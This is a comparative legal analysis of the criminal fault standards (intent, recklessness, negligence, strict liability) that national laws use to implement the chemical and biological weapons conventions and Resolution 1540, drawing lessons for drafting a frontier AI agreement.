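# Different mental-state standards in national laws that implement the chemical, biological and Resolution 1540 weapons obligations, and what they mean for a frontier AI agreement

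## What the three instruments require, and the levels of criminal fault

Many countries make it a crime for a private person to produce, hold or trade in chemical or biological weapons, and three international instruments oblige them to prohibit this. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological and toxin weapons. The Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires every UN member to prevent private groups and individuals from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

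All three instruments bind states, not individuals, so a chemist or shipping agent can be convicted only under a national statute. The legislature that passed the statute decided what the accused must have intended, known, risked or neglected to be convicted. This requirement is the offence's mental-state standard, or fault standard. Some legislatures punish only deliberate conduct, others also punish careless conduct, and for certain offences the offender's state of mind does not matter.

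Drafters of a criminal clause for a frontier AI agreement (a proposed international agreement that would limit or license the training of the most capable AI models) face the same choice. They can draw on decades of national practice under the weapons instruments, which leave the fault standard open.

### The words of the instruments

Article VII of the CWC is the most detailed of the three texts. Its first paragraph requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention prohibits states from doing, including by "enacting penal legislation", and to extend that legislation to its own nationals wherever they act. The paragraph does not specify what an offender must have known or intended.

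The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, also left the point open. According to OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a note to the member states, penal legislation may carry either criminal or administrative sanctions, so an administrative fine could count. The note reproduces a model prohibition from 1996 that begins "No person shall" and lists developing, producing, possessing, transferring and other acts, without the words "knowingly" or "intentionally". The note attaches words of fault to only one offence, and it is a marginal one. Some states had thought it necessary to punish acts such as "wilfully or negligently" violating the convention's confidentiality rules.

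Article IV of the BWC is less specific and does not mention crimes, penalties or nationals abroad. Each state, following its own constitutional procedures, must take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" anyone from developing, making, storing, acquiring or keeping biological weapons on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. In *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) treats the necessary measures as dependent on each state's circumstances and legal system. A meeting report from CBW Events describes the article as "a positive obligation to self-enforce a negative obligation", one that covers private activity as well as the government's own. Article IV does not list transfer, which Article III forbids to states according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, but a review conference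 later asked states to cover it as well.

Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 requires states to adopt "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using the weapons. A non-state actor is anyone who acts without the lawful authority of a state. Paragraph 3 requires controls on exports, trans-shipment and end users, with "appropriate criminal or civil penalties" for violations. A state may therefore choose civil penalties for export violations, in which case it does not have to set a level of criminal fault for them.

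Two phrases in paragraph 2 come close to naming a mental state. The laws must prohibit the listed acts "in particular for terrorist purposes", but "in particular" only adds emphasis, so the paragraph also covers someone who makes a nerve agent out of curiosity. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing. Most legal systems require some form of intent or knowledge for at least some of these, but the resolution leaves their definition to national law. Bauer (2013), in *WMD-Related Dual-Use Trade Control Offences in the European Union*, found no international legal standards on penalties for proliferation offences, and noted that even EU states interpret attempt, aiding, negligence and intent differently.

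### What the official tables record

Both the OPCW and the Security Council's 1540 Committee, which follows up on the resolution, publish tables of national laws, but lawyers can't use them to compare fault standards.

The tables in OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012) record whether each state's law contains the convention's prohibitions, backs them with penalties, defines a chemical weapon as the treaty does, and applies to nationals abroad. Other columns cover particular groups of chemicals. In July 2012, 132 states had the prohibitions and 132 had the penalties. An "X" under penalties means that penal sanctions apply to a breach, but the column does not show whether they apply to a careless one. The mark may be based only on the state's own assessment of its law.

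The OPCW's other aids have the same gap. *National implementing legislation*, its checklist of what a statute must contain, covers prohibitions, definitions, penalties and application abroad, but has no entry for fault. Its *Survey of National Implementing Legislation* (2001) sorted extracts from national statutes under eighteen topics, including "penal provisions" but not the mental element. Anyone who read all the extracts on penal provisions would presumably have found the statutes' wording on fault, but the OPCW supplied the extracts only in hard copy.

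In 1998, only 40 of 119 member states had reported any measures. OPCW (2025) counted 166 of 193 with legislation, including 130 whose laws cover all the "initial measures" the organisation looks for. But a state that punishes only proven intent and a state that punishes simple carelessness could both meet every item on that checklist.

The 1540 Committee keeps a matrix for each state. The committee's *1540 Matrices* explains that an "X" shows only that the committee found evidence of a relevant measure, and that the matrices do not measure compliance. They can also lack detail about the offences. For example, the penalties column of Germany's matrix (1540 Committee, 2020) cites section 20 of the War Weapons Control Act and section 17 of the act that implements the CWC for the manufacture, acquisition or transfer of chemical weapons. It lists only the section numbers, with no information about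 intent or negligence.

The tables are unreliable even on what they do record. Gibson and Shirazyan (2012), in *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, searched the matrices of 179 states, all approved in late 2010, for laws that reach conduct abroad. They found such laws in 51 states, 50 of which had one for chemical weapons. The OPCW's tables of July 2012 list 116 states with one. New laws passed in the intervening twenty months are unlikely to explain the difference, so the two bodies were probably collecting different information. Gibson and Shirazyan also had to consult national reports and statutes, which they did for 36 states, to find the legal basis on which the laws reached abroad. Comparing fault standards requires doing the same for every state.

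### From intent to strict liability

Suppose a trader ships a drum of thiodiglycol to a buyer overseas. Makers of inks and dyes use the chemical as a solvent, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas. The buyer turns out to run a weapons workshop. Whether the trader has committed a crime depends on the fault standard in her country's law.

| Fault standard | What the court must find | The trader who meets it |
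|---|---|---|
| Intent | She aimed at the prohibited act or result or, in many systems, was certain that it would follow | She ships the drum so that the buyer can make mustard gas, or ships it for the money, certain that he will |
| Knowledge | She was aware that a given fact exists | She knows what the workshop makes, whatever she feels about it |
| Willfulness (US export law) | She knew that her conduct was unlawful | She knows that the law forbids the shipment |
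| Conditional intent, or *dolus eventualis* (civil-law systems) | She foresaw a possible result and accepted it | She suspects the buyer and ships anyway, reconciled to the worst |
| Recklessness (common-law systems) | She was aware of an unjustified risk and took it | She suspects the buyer and ships anyway |
| Gross negligence (*Leichtfertigkeit* in German law, serious negligence in EU law) | She failed badly to take care | A new company with no website orders far more than any ink maker could use, and she notices nothing odd |
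| Negligence | She failed to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken | She skips a routine check on the buyer |
| Strict liability | She did the act; on at least one element, fault is irrelevant | She shipped the drum |

Willfulness does not quite belong on the same scale as the other standards, because it concerns the law, while they concern facts such as what the drum holds or what the buyer plans. A trader who knows everything about the workshop but honestly believes that her shipment is legal acts knowingly but not willfully. A legislature can also keep a standard and change who has to prove it. Under a reverse burden, the trader must prove that she did not know, and if she has no evidence either way, she loses, much as she would under strict liability.

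Recklessness and conditional intent are the hardest levels to compare because they largely overlap. Suppose the trader has read a newspaper story that links her buyer to an army laboratory. If she doesn't care and ships the drum anyway, she is reckless in a common-law country and has conditional intent in a civil-law one. Now suppose she telephones the buyer first and is sincerely reassured by an explanation that would not have satisfied a careful person. She is still aware of a risk, so under common law she is still reckless if the risk was unjustified. But she has not accepted the result, so a civil-law court that believes her will find what German lawyers call conscious negligence, and must acquit her if the statute punishes only intent.

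The two standards also differ in that recklessness includes a judgement about whether the risk was worth taking, so a common-law court can weigh the usefulness of the trade against the danger. Conditional intent is defined only by what the trader foresaw and whether she accepted it. Courts cannot observe acceptance directly, so judges infer it from circumstances such as the likelihood and gravity of the harm. This probably brings the two standards closer in practice than their definitions suggest.

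The labels cause more confusion than the definitions. Civil-law systems count conditional intent as intent, so a statute that punishes whoever acts "intentionally" usually covers a trader who saw the risk and accepted it. An English-speaking reader of the translated statute may well assume that it does not, because common-law systems treat recklessness as a separate, lower standard, which does not satisfy a statute that requires intent. Two laws that use the same word can therefore lead to a conviction in one country and an acquittal in the other for the same conduct.

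### A standard for each element

So far the trader has had a single state of mind towards a single fact. Real offences have several parts, which lawyers call elements, and each can have its own mental-state standard. For example, the elements of exporting a listed chemical without a licence are the act (sending the drum abroad), the nature of the object (the drum holds a listed chemical) and the lack of permission (there is no licence).

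Suppose the supplier mislabelled the drum as glycerine. The trader means to ship it, so her act is intentional. If the law requires her to know what the drum holds, she is innocent. If it requires negligence, she is guilty only if a careful trader would have asked questions or tested a sample. If liability on this element is strict, she is guilty. Now suppose the label was right, but a clerk wrongly told her that the licence had come through. She knows what she is shipping, so her guilt depends on the standard for the third element, the lack of a licence.

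Calling a crime "an intent offence" is therefore an incomplete description. A statute may require intent for the shipping, knowledge of the contents and no mental state regarding the licence. Such a crime is usually called a strict liability offence, even though a prosecutor must still prove intent and knowledge.

Legal systems differ on how to handle a trader who knows that the drum holds thiodiglycol but doesn't know that thiodiglycol is on the control list. Her ignorance may excuse her if the listing counts as a fact about the chemical, but usually won't if it counts as a matter of law, unless the statute requires willfulness. The three instruments give no guidance on how to signal these choices. National legislatures decide that when they draft their statutes, and sometimes use a single adverb at the start of a long sentence.

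### The general purpose criterion

The second element is the difficult one for the weapons offences themselves, because the same thiodiglycol that is a solvent in an ink factory is a chemical weapon in the workshop. Both conventions therefore define the forbidden object by the purpose for which someone holds it, which is called the general purpose criterion.

Article II of the CWC counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, agriculture, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement. The types and quantities must also be consistent with the permitted purpose. In its *Fundamental Provisions*, India's national authority for the convention (NACWC)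 calls the purpose condition the "intent aspect" and the condition on types and quantities an objective element that protects against abuse of the first. A stated plan to make ink would therefore not be enough to exempt twenty tonnes of thiodiglycol stored in a barn.

Article I of the BWC uses a slightly different test. It covers biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...". A court can assess justification by asking what the stock could reasonably be for, so the test depends less on what the holder had in mind. The court must still consider purpose, because the same anthrax culture could be used in a vaccine laboratory or in an attack.

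A national law that copies the CWC definition without mentioning intent or knowledge appears to impose strict liability, but the court must still consider someone's purpose unless the prosecutor can rely on the quantities alone.

The definition does not specify whose purpose counts. This hardly matters between states, but it may decide a criminal trial, since the trader intends to sell a solvent and her buyer intends to make a weapon. If her purpose counts, the drum is not a chemical weapon while she holds it (provided the quantity is consistent with that purpose), and the prosecutor must argue that she assisted the buyer's crime. If the buyer's purpose counts, she has shipped a chemical weapon, and the fault standard for the purpose element determines whether the prosecutor must prove that she knew of the buyer's plans, suspected them, or merely failed to ask.

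Rules based on lists avoid the problem. The CWC restricts transfers of certain scheduled chemicals to states outside the convention, and Resolution 1540 ties its export controls to materials covered by treaties, multilateral arrangements or national control lists. Under these rules, a court can usually settle the nature of the object by identifying the material. States can also end up with a list-based approach unintentionally. In the OPCW's 2012 figures, 132 states had the CWC's prohibitions, but only 121 had linked them to a definition that fully reflects Article II. Armenia was one of those without the link. So in at least eleven states the prohibition lacked some or all of the treaty's definition, and a court there may not have had to consider purpose in the same way, or at all.

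## Finding the mental element in a national law

To find out whether the trader has committed a crime in a given country, a reader needs that country's weapons statute and usually its general criminal law as well, because many weapons statutes contain no word of fault at all. The following order of reading works in most systems:

1. Look for express fault words, such as "knowingly" or "negligently", and work out which elements each one governs.
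2. Where an element has no fault word, apply the default rule of the country's general criminal law.
3. Check whether the definition of the forbidden object depends on a purpose, and on whose.
4. Find out which side has to prove each point.
5. Look for a separate, lesser offence that punishes negligence. It may be in a later subsection or in another act.
6. Look for an administrative penalty beneath the criminal offences, such as the loss of a licence.

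Express fault words don't always settle what mental state an offence requires. Between 2001 and 2003, Hong Kong's legislators examined a bill that would implement the CWC and took most of its prohibitions from a British act. One clause prohibited military preparations by anyone "intending to use a chemical weapon". The clause expressly required intent, but it was unclear whether the accused must also know that the object is a chemical weapon. In a December 2002 paper, *Chemical Weapons (Convention) Bill*, Hong Kong Government officials reported that their own lawyer was unsure. They offered to add a defence of ignorance to remove the doubt, but the government had dropped the idea by April 2003.

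The bill also required anyone who found an article that he "believes may be a chemical weapon" to report it. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Report of the Bills Committee on Chemical Weapons (Convention) Bill* records that the government agreed to insert "reasonably" before "believes". According to the report, prosecutors would then have to prove what a reasonable man would have believed, not what the accused did believe. On that interpretation, the amendment changed a test of actual belief into something close to negligence. The interpretation may be wrong, since on an ordinary reading a person who "reasonably believes" something must also believe it.

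### The default rules

Under section 15 of the German *Criminal Code*, only intentional conduct is criminal unless the law expressly punishes negligence. The Code does not define intent, but German courts include conditional intent in it. Under section 16, a trader who is unaware of a fact that forms part of the offence, such as what a drum contains, lacks intent, though she may still be guilty of a negligence offence if one exists. Under section 17, a trader who knows the facts but does not realise that she is breaking the law escapes conviction only if she could not have avoided the mistake. Otherwise the court will convict her but may reduce her sentence.

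France has a similar rule with a different structure. Legifrance's *Code pénal* (2022) divides offences, from most to least serious, into *crimes*, *délits* and *contraventions*. Article 121-3 requires intent for every *crime* and *délit*, except that another law may make carelessness or deliberately endangering others a *délit*. A *crime* therefore always requires intent. When judging carelessness, a court considers the person's tasks and competence, so it would presumably expect more of a chemical trader than of a householder.

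The French Penal Code leaves "intention" undefined, and French courts, unlike German ones, do not generally count the mere acceptance of a risk as intent. *Contraventions*, the least serious offences, fall outside the rule on intent. The government defines them by regulation, so a reader who searches only the statutes will miss them. Ponseille notes that the legislature amended Article 121-3 in 1996 and again in 2000, so the date of the text also matters.

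Where an Australian federal offence specifies no fault for an element, section 5.6 of the Criminal Code supplies a default, which is intention for conduct and recklessness for circumstances and results. The trader must then have meant to ship the drum and have been at least reckless about its contents. The Attorney-General's Department's guide for practitioners, *5.6 Offences that do not specify fault elements*, calls this section the "central switchpoint" of the scheme. The legislature can remove the fault requirement from an element only by expressly making liability "strict" or "absolute". Such offences are not uncommon, according to the department's *5.1 Fault elements*, but they are usually specialised and carry minor penalties.

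England has no general criminal code, and its judges supply a missing mental element by presumption. In the leading case, *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), a teacher had let rooms in a farmhouse to tenants who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge, and she was convicted of being concerned in the management of premises used for that purpose. The House of Lords quashed the conviction, holding that when a statute creates a serious offence without mentioning fault, courts must presume that Parliament meant to require a guilty mind.

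A court can set the presumption aside, which makes the English default less predictable than the German one. The test comes from *Gammon*, a 1984 case that the Privy Council decided on appeal from Hong Kong. As the Hong Kong Government summarised it in a February 2003 paper, the statute must deal with a matter of social concern, such as public safety, and strict liability must help to achieve the statute's object by making people more vigilant. A weapons statute easily meets the first condition, but the second is debatable. The judges in *Gammon* also regarded the presumption as particularly strong for offences that are "truly criminal".

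Canada's Supreme Court sorted offences into three categories in *R v Sault Ste Marie* (1978). For true crimes, the prosecution must prove a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. For "strict liability" offences, it must prove only the act, but the accused can avoid conviction by proving that she took reasonable care. "Absolute liability" offences do not allow that defence. The court presumed that public-welfare offences, such as pollution, are strict liability unless the legislature clearly intended absolute liability. In 1985 it added that combining absolute liability with possible imprisonment violates the constitution.

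### One sentence in five countries

Suppose that all five countries enact the same provision, "No person shall transfer a listed chemical without a licence". It carries a maximum of five years in prison and has no word, such as "knowingly", that specifies a mental state. The trader has no licence, and her drum of thiodiglycol is labelled "glycerine".

| Country | Default standard for the drum's contents | She suspects that the label is false and ships anyway | She believes the label but skips a routine check |
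|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Intent, including conditional intent | Guilty if she accepted the risk | Not guilty |
| France | Intent | Probably not guilty, unless the court infers that she knew | Not guilty |
| Australia | Recklessness | Guilty if the risk was substantial and unjustified | Not guilty |
| England | Knowledge, unless the court sets the presumption aside | Guilty if she deliberately shut her eyes to the truth, or if the court sets the presumption aside | Guilty only if the court sets the presumption aside |
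| Canada | A guilty mind for a true crime; reasonable care for a public-welfare offence | Guilty in either category | Guilty if the court sees a public-welfare offence |

The careless trader is not criminally liable in three of the countries. In the other two, her liability depends on how a judge classifies the offence, and she may not learn that until her trial. So states that copied the OPCW's model clause, which also lacks fault words, may not have created the same crime.

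### Section 2 of the UK Chemical Weapons Act

Section 2 of the UK's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* is a good test of the procedure, because a reader who looks only at the fault words will badly misjudge the section. Subsection (1) prohibits using a chemical weapon, developing or producing one, possessing one, taking part in its transfer, and engaging in military preparations "intending to use" one. Only the last of these has a fault word. The maximum penalty under subsection (8) is life imprisonment.

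With a penalty that severe, the English presumption would normally require the prosecution to prove that the accused knew what she had. But subsection (6) makes ignorance a defence to use, possession and transfer. That defence would be pointless if the prosecution already had to prove knowledge, so Parliament must have displaced the presumption for knowledge in those offences.

The definition restores part of the fault requirement. Under subsection (3), an object is not a chemical weapon if the person acts "with the intention that the object will be used only for permitted purposes". A court must take the types and quantities into account when it decides whether that was the person's intention. (Subsection (2) has a similar rule for use.) The exclusion is needed because the Act counts as toxic any chemical that can kill, permanently harm or temporarily incapacitate through its action on life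 processes, which would include household bleach. It also means that, in the UK, the accused's own purpose counts. If the trader honestly intends her thiodiglycol to be used for ink, she has not transferred a chemical weapon, even if her buyer plans to make mustard gas.

Subsection (3) does not specify who must prove the purpose. Subsection (6) requires the accused to "prove" her defence, and the absence of such words in subsection (3) suggests that the prosecution must show that she lacked a purely permitted purpose. English courts sometimes place the burden on an accused who relies on a permission. In *Fantasia Productions Ltd v London Borough of Redbridge*, a case about outdoor advertisements, two lower courts required the company to prove that it had the necessary permission, and the company appealed. But a permission is a document that its holder can produce, whereas the purpose in subsection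 (3) is part of what makes the object a weapon.

Government lawyers in Hong Kong took a similar view of their near-copy of the section. The Hong Kong Government told legislators that the prosecution must prove every element, including that the object was a chemical weapon, but need not prove that the accused knew it was one. This was only advice on a bill and does not bind any court.

On this reading, the prosecution in a possession case must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused controlled the object and knew she had it, because English courts treat that knowledge as part of "possession". It does not have to prove that she recognised the object as a weapon, but it must also prove that the object is a toxic chemical, a precursor or a device of the kind the Act defines, and that she did not intend it only for permitted purposes.

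The accused can then rely on subsection (6) by proving either that she did not know or suspect what the object was and had no "reason to suspect" it, or that she did know or suspect and took all reasonable steps to inform the authorities as soon as she reasonably could. A trader who honestly plans to sell solvent hardly needs this defence, because subsection (3) already protects her. It matters more to a warehouse keeper who stores a sealed drum and has no plans for its contents. If a reasonable person would have suspected something, his defence fails even if he suspected nothing. He is therefore held to a negligence standard and bears the burden of proof, for an offence that carries a life sentence.

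The defence does not cover producing a weapon, so it is unclear whether a chemist is liable if his experiment yields a toxic by-product that he doesn't know about and so has no plans for. Either he is liable without fault, or the ordinary presumption of fault still protects him because nothing in subsection (6) displaces it for production. A court would probably choose the second reading, given the penalty, and subsection (7) preserves any other defence the accused may have.

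What the accused must do under subsection (6) depends on whether the burden is legal or evidential. A legal (or persuasive) burden requires her to convince the court that her account is more likely true than not. An evidential burden requires only enough evidence to raise the issue, after which the prosecution must disprove her account beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the warehouse keeper would be convicted under a legal burden but acquitted under an evidential one.

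No reported judgment appears to have decided whether subsection (6) imposes a legal or an evidential burden. The word "prove" points to a legal burden. In *Roger S v Havering London Borough Council* (2002), the Court of Appeal found that a defence in the Trade Marks Act imposed a legal burden, and that this was compatible with the presumption of innocence in Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights. In a firearms case published by the National Archives, a trial judge also placed a legal burden on a person accused of possessing a convertible imitation gun.

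The House of Lords decision in *R v Lambert* (2001) supports the opposite reading and is the closer precedent. The accused had carried a bag of cocaine and denied knowing that it held drugs. In almost the same words as subsection (6), the drugs statute required him to prove that he had neither believed nor suspected nor had reason to suspect it. He too faced a possible life sentence. Most of the judges thought that a legal burden would breach Article 6(2) and read "prove" as imposing only an evidential one. They did not need to settle this to decide the appeal, because the Human Rights Act did not apply to his trial. Later courts have decided statute by statute. Under the guidance that followed *Attorney General's Reference (No.1 of 2004)*, as Police Professional's *Reversing the burden of proof* summarises it, a court considers whether it can justify a legal burden and, if not, whether it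 can reduce it to an evidential one. A court would more likely than not treat the burden in subsection (6) as evidential, because the wording is so close to that in *Lambert* and the offence carries a possible life sentence, whereas trade mark offences carry at most ten years.

A drafter can avoid the dispute by using a formula reproduced in the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Examples of "evidential burden" defence provisions in Hong Kong Legislation* (2021). Under this formula, the accused establishes a defence if there is "sufficient evidence to raise an issue" and the prosecution fails to prove the contrary.

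The Act has no separate negligence offence for weapons, but it does have a lesser licensing offence. Under section 19 of the Act as the UK Parliament passed it in 1996, anyone who uses, makes or holds a chemical on the convention's strictest list without a licence, but for a permitted purpose, faces only a fine. Other lesser offences are in the Poisons Act, so a reader who checks only the Chemical Weapons Act will miss them. JD Spicer Zeb Solicitors' *Not Guilty*, a defence firm's account of one of its own cases, describes a client who pleaded guilty to five strict liability counts of possessing substances controlled under the Poisons Act. A jury then acquitted him of the explosives and chemical weapons charges.

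Besides the offences, the law gives the minister administrative powers that do not require a conviction. The minister can revoke a licence by serving a notice. If the minister has reasonable cause to believe that an object is a chemical weapon, he can have it seized and later destroyed, and can recover the cost from whoever last possessed it.

### Common misreadings

In Germany, France and Australia, an offence with no fault word in its text still requires proof of fault, at least if the offence is serious. Common-law readers tend to mistake such an offence for one of strict liability. Civil-law readers are wrong to assume that an English or Canadian offence without fault words requires intent.

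Translated fault words are just as risky. In the English version of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) on droit-bilingue.ch, a person acts "wilfully" if he regards a result as possible and accepts it. This standard, conditional intent, is much easier to prove than willfulness in US export law. The only safe course is to use the definition in the original code instead of the English label.

"Strict liability" also varies in meaning. In Canada it leaves the accused a defence of reasonable care, and in Australia a defence of reasonable mistake of fact, which absolute liability removes. The Hong Kong officials used the term for an offence in which liability was strict on a single element.

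Under strict liability, the offender's state of mind is still relevant to sentencing. In *R v Harry Whittaker sentencing remarks*, Judge Simon Mayo (2026) sentenced a man who had pleaded guilty under the Poisons Act to possessing 7.5 kilograms of potassium cyanide, labelled "Weapon of mass destruction". The maximum sentence was two years. The judge could not be sure that Whittaker had a settled intent to use his chemicals or explosives violently, but he applied a sentencing guideline under which culpability remains important even for strict liability offences. He found Whittaker's culpability high and set a sentence of 18 months for the cyanide, which he reduced to 12 for the guilty plea.

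## Fault standards in chemical and biological weapons offences

Germany and Austria both punish people who make, hold or trade in chemical and biological weapons, but they require different levels of fault. An engineer who carelessly helps a weapons project can go to prison in Germany, whereas Austria's main weapons provision covers only intentional acts. The two countries still look much alike in the tables of the OPCW and the 1540 Committee. The difference doesn't appear in the published surveys either, because they count prohibitions, penalties and reach abroad. A comparison of fault therefore has to start from the wording of the statutes.

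The main weapons offences follow four patterns. US law requires knowledge. German and Swiss law punish intentional offences heavily and negligent ones lightly. Austrian law punishes only intentional offences, but the sentence rises if the offender knew where the weapons were going. The UK's Biological Weapons Act mostly does not specify a fault standard, so the courts must determine it. The table also includes the UK Chemical Weapons Act for comparison.

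| Offence | Fault for the act | Fault for the nature of the object | Who must prove it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, chemical weapons (section 229) | Knowledge | Knowledge; the definition depends on purpose | Prosecution | Any number of years; death or life imprisonment if someone dies |
| US, biological agents for use as a weapon (section 175(a)) | Knowledge | Knowledge, plus a weapons purpose | Prosecution | Life |
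| US, unjustified possession of a biological agent (section 175(b)) | Knowledge | Knowledge of the agent; objective test of justification | Prosecution | 10 years |
| US, transfer of a listed agent to an unregistered person (section 175b(b)) | Not stated | For the recipient's status, knowledge or "reasonable cause to believe" | Prosecution | 5 years |
| Germany, section 20 | Intent, or negligence (gross negligence for assisting or inducing) | The same | Prosecution | Intent 15 years; negligence 3 years |
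| Switzerland, Article 34 | Intent or negligence | The same | Prosecution | Intent 10 years; negligence 1 year |
| Austria, section 177a | Intent | Intent; knowledge of the destination or use raises the penalty | Prosecution | 10 years; 15 if she knows of a war at the destination; life if she knows of the planned use |
| UK, biological weapons (section 1(1)) | Not stated; courts presume a guilty mind | Probably knowledge; objective test of justification | Prosecution | Life |
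| UK, transfer of a biological agent (section 1(1A)) | Not stated | Knowledge or "reason to believe" that a non-peaceful use is likely | Prosecution | Life |
| UK, possession of a chemical weapon (section 2) | Knowledge of having the object | Knowledge, suspicion or "reason to suspect" | Accused, for ignorance | Life |

### Knowledge in US law

Section 229 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful for any person "knowingly" to develop, produce, acquire, transfer, possess, use or threaten to use a chemical weapon, or to help someone else do so. Because "knowingly" comes before the whole list, it applies to every act on it. A trader who never wondered about her buyer has committed no offence under this section, however careless she was. If she suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it, she is at greater risk of conviction, because US courts treat deliberate blindness as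 knowledge.

The definition in the U.S. Code's *Chapter 11B* (2011) follows the CWC's general purpose criterion and, like the treaty, leaves open whose intention counts. It also does not specify who must prove the purpose. The chapter makes a peaceful purpose an "affirmative defense" against forfeiture of property, which normally means that the accused must prove it. It has no such rule for the offence itself, so Congress presumably meant the prosecution to prove the purpose at trial.

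If the offence results in death, the sentence is death or life imprisonment, and the statute specifies no mental state for the death. On that wording, an offender who meant only to give his victim a rash would face at least life imprisonment if she died.

The Attorney General can also sue in a civil court for up to $100,000 per violation. The government must still show that the defendant knowingly violated section 229, but only that this is more likely than not. The US therefore lowers the standard of proof for the lesser sanction, rather than the standard of fault as Germany does.

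Section 175, which covers biological weapons, requires a purpose as well as knowledge. The offender must knowingly make, hold or transfer the agent "for use as a weapon", and the maximum sentence is life. In October 2001, during the investigation into the anthrax letters, Congress added a lesser offence that does not require a weapons purpose. A person faces up to ten years in prison if she knowingly possesses an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies in the circumstances. It is unclear whether she must also know that the amount was excessive. The chemical weapons chapter has no equivalent offence, so a prosecutor who can prove possession but not a hostile plan has an easier case against someone who holds a biological culture than against someone who holds a chemical precursor.

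US law punishes carelessness in one place. Anyone who holds "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins on a federal list, must register. Under section 175b, a person who transfers a select agent to someone unregistered faces up to five years in prison if she knows "or has reasonable cause to believe" that the recipient is not registered. That standard is close to negligence, but it covers only the recipient's registration. Possessing a select agent without registration carries the same maximum sentence, and the possession must be knowing. But "knowingly" comes directly before "possesses", and the agent's listing and the missing registration follow in a separate clause, so a prosecutor could argue that a researcher need not have known about either.

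Another part of section 175b bars fugitives, people with serious criminal records and certain others from having listed agents at all. Congress reworded it in 2019. According to a congressional committee report, the new structure was meant to make clear exactly which conduct and agents the section covers.

Smallpox virus has had its own offence, section 175c, since 2004. Anyone who knowingly produces, acquires or possesses the virus faces at least 25 years in prison, and a peaceful purpose is no excuse unless the Secretary of Health and Human Services has authorised the work. The fault standard is the same as for holding an unregistered select agent, but the minimum sentence is five times the maximum for that offence. Penalties in US law thus depend mostly on what the object is and what it is for, and very little on the degree of fault.

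### Intent with a negligence tier in Germany and Switzerland

Section 20 of Germany's War Weapons Control Act covers direct handling of chemical or biological weapons, which includes developing, making, trading in, acquiring, transferring, importing and exporting them. It also makes it an offence to induce someone else to do so or to "fördern" what that person does. The unofficial English *War Weapons Control Act* misleadingly translates this verb as "encourage". The German verb covers practical help, such as supplying a valve or a drawing, and the English version of the Swiss statute translates it as "assisting".

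Penalties depend on fault under the April 2017 text of the Act (*Ausführungsgesetz zu Artikel 26 Abs. 2 des Grundgesetzes*, 1961). An intentional offender faces at least two years in prison, or three months to five years in a less serious case. A negligent offender faces up to three years in prison or a fine. Simple negligence is enough to convict someone who handles the weapons directly, but the prosecution must prove gross negligence to convict someone who induces or assists such handling.

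Under Germany's general rules on accomplices, a helper is guilty only if he intended to help someone else commit an intentional crime. Section 20 is wider because it makes assisting an offence in its own right, so a supplier can be convicted without that intent.

The same Act sets different fault standards for other weapons. Making or trading in conventional war weapons without a licence carries one to five years in prison if intentional and up to two years if negligent. But someone who carries such weapons between foreign ports on a German ship without a licence is guilty only if he did so "intentionally or knowingly", which excludes both conditional intent and negligence. A company that carelessly fails to keep its weapons register faces an administrative fine of up to 5,000 euros. The state can also confiscate weapons from an offender who was not at fault, if the country's welfare requires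 it.

Germany also treats chemical and biological weapons slightly differently. Section 20 exempts the official destruction of chemical weapons but not of biological ones, and section 22 exempts the official acts of NATO forces only if they concern chemical weapons. This is probably because American chemical weapons were still in West Germany when parliament rewrote the Act in 1990.

Article 34 of Switzerland's War Material Act, or *Bundesgesetz vom 13. Dezember 1996 über das Kriegsmaterial* (1996), covers much the same acts with a simpler rule. The maximum prison sentence is ten years for intent and one year for negligence, with a monetary penalty as the alternative in both cases. The negligence rule applies to "the act" without distinguishing between direct handling and assistance. On its wording, a Swiss supplier is therefore liable for simple negligence where a German supplier would be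 liable only for gross negligence, though the Swiss maximum is a third of the German one.

Suppose the trader sold thiodiglycol to the workshop, honestly believing it was for ink, and the buyer made mustard gas with it. If her only mistake was skipping a routine check, she could face up to a year in prison in Switzerland but would not be guilty under the German section. If she also ignored the fact that the order was absurdly large and came from a company with no website, her carelessness was probably gross, and she could face up to three years in prison in Germany. The US and Austrian weapons offences would not apply to her in either case.

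Germany and Switzerland both extend these rules, including the negligence offences, to conduct abroad, regardless of the local law. The German rule covers German nationals. The Swiss rule also covers foreigners who live in Switzerland, but only if the act violates an international agreement that binds Switzerland.

### The German dispute of 1990

The German rule on careless helpers came out of a dispute between the two chambers of parliament. The participants argued openly about where to set the fault standard and how it would affect science.

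In 1989 the public learned that German companies and technicians had been helping with weapons projects abroad, including what looked like a poison gas plant in Libya. The government responded with a bill to tighten export controls and penalties. In the Bundestag debate on 1 June 1990, the Christian Democrat Kittelmann said that no German citizen or technology should contribute to nuclear, biological or chemical weapons anywhere in the world (*Plenarprotokoll 11/215*, 1990). He said that Germany would have the most far-reaching export controls of any country and that the American administration fully approved.

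The text before the chamber was milder than this suggests, because the economics committee had narrowed the offence of grossly negligent assistance. The assistance had to be more than insignificant, and the offence did not cover the spread of knowledge in science and research. The committee apparently wanted to protect people in civilian research who acted in good faith and later found they had helped a weapons programme.

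The opposition Social Democrats tried to remove both limits before the vote. Their amendment, the Bundestag's *Änderungsantrag der Fraktion der SPD* (1990), would have made any grossly negligent assistance punishable. They argued that the committee was about to weaken positions the government had already accepted. The Bundestag passed the bill with the limits.

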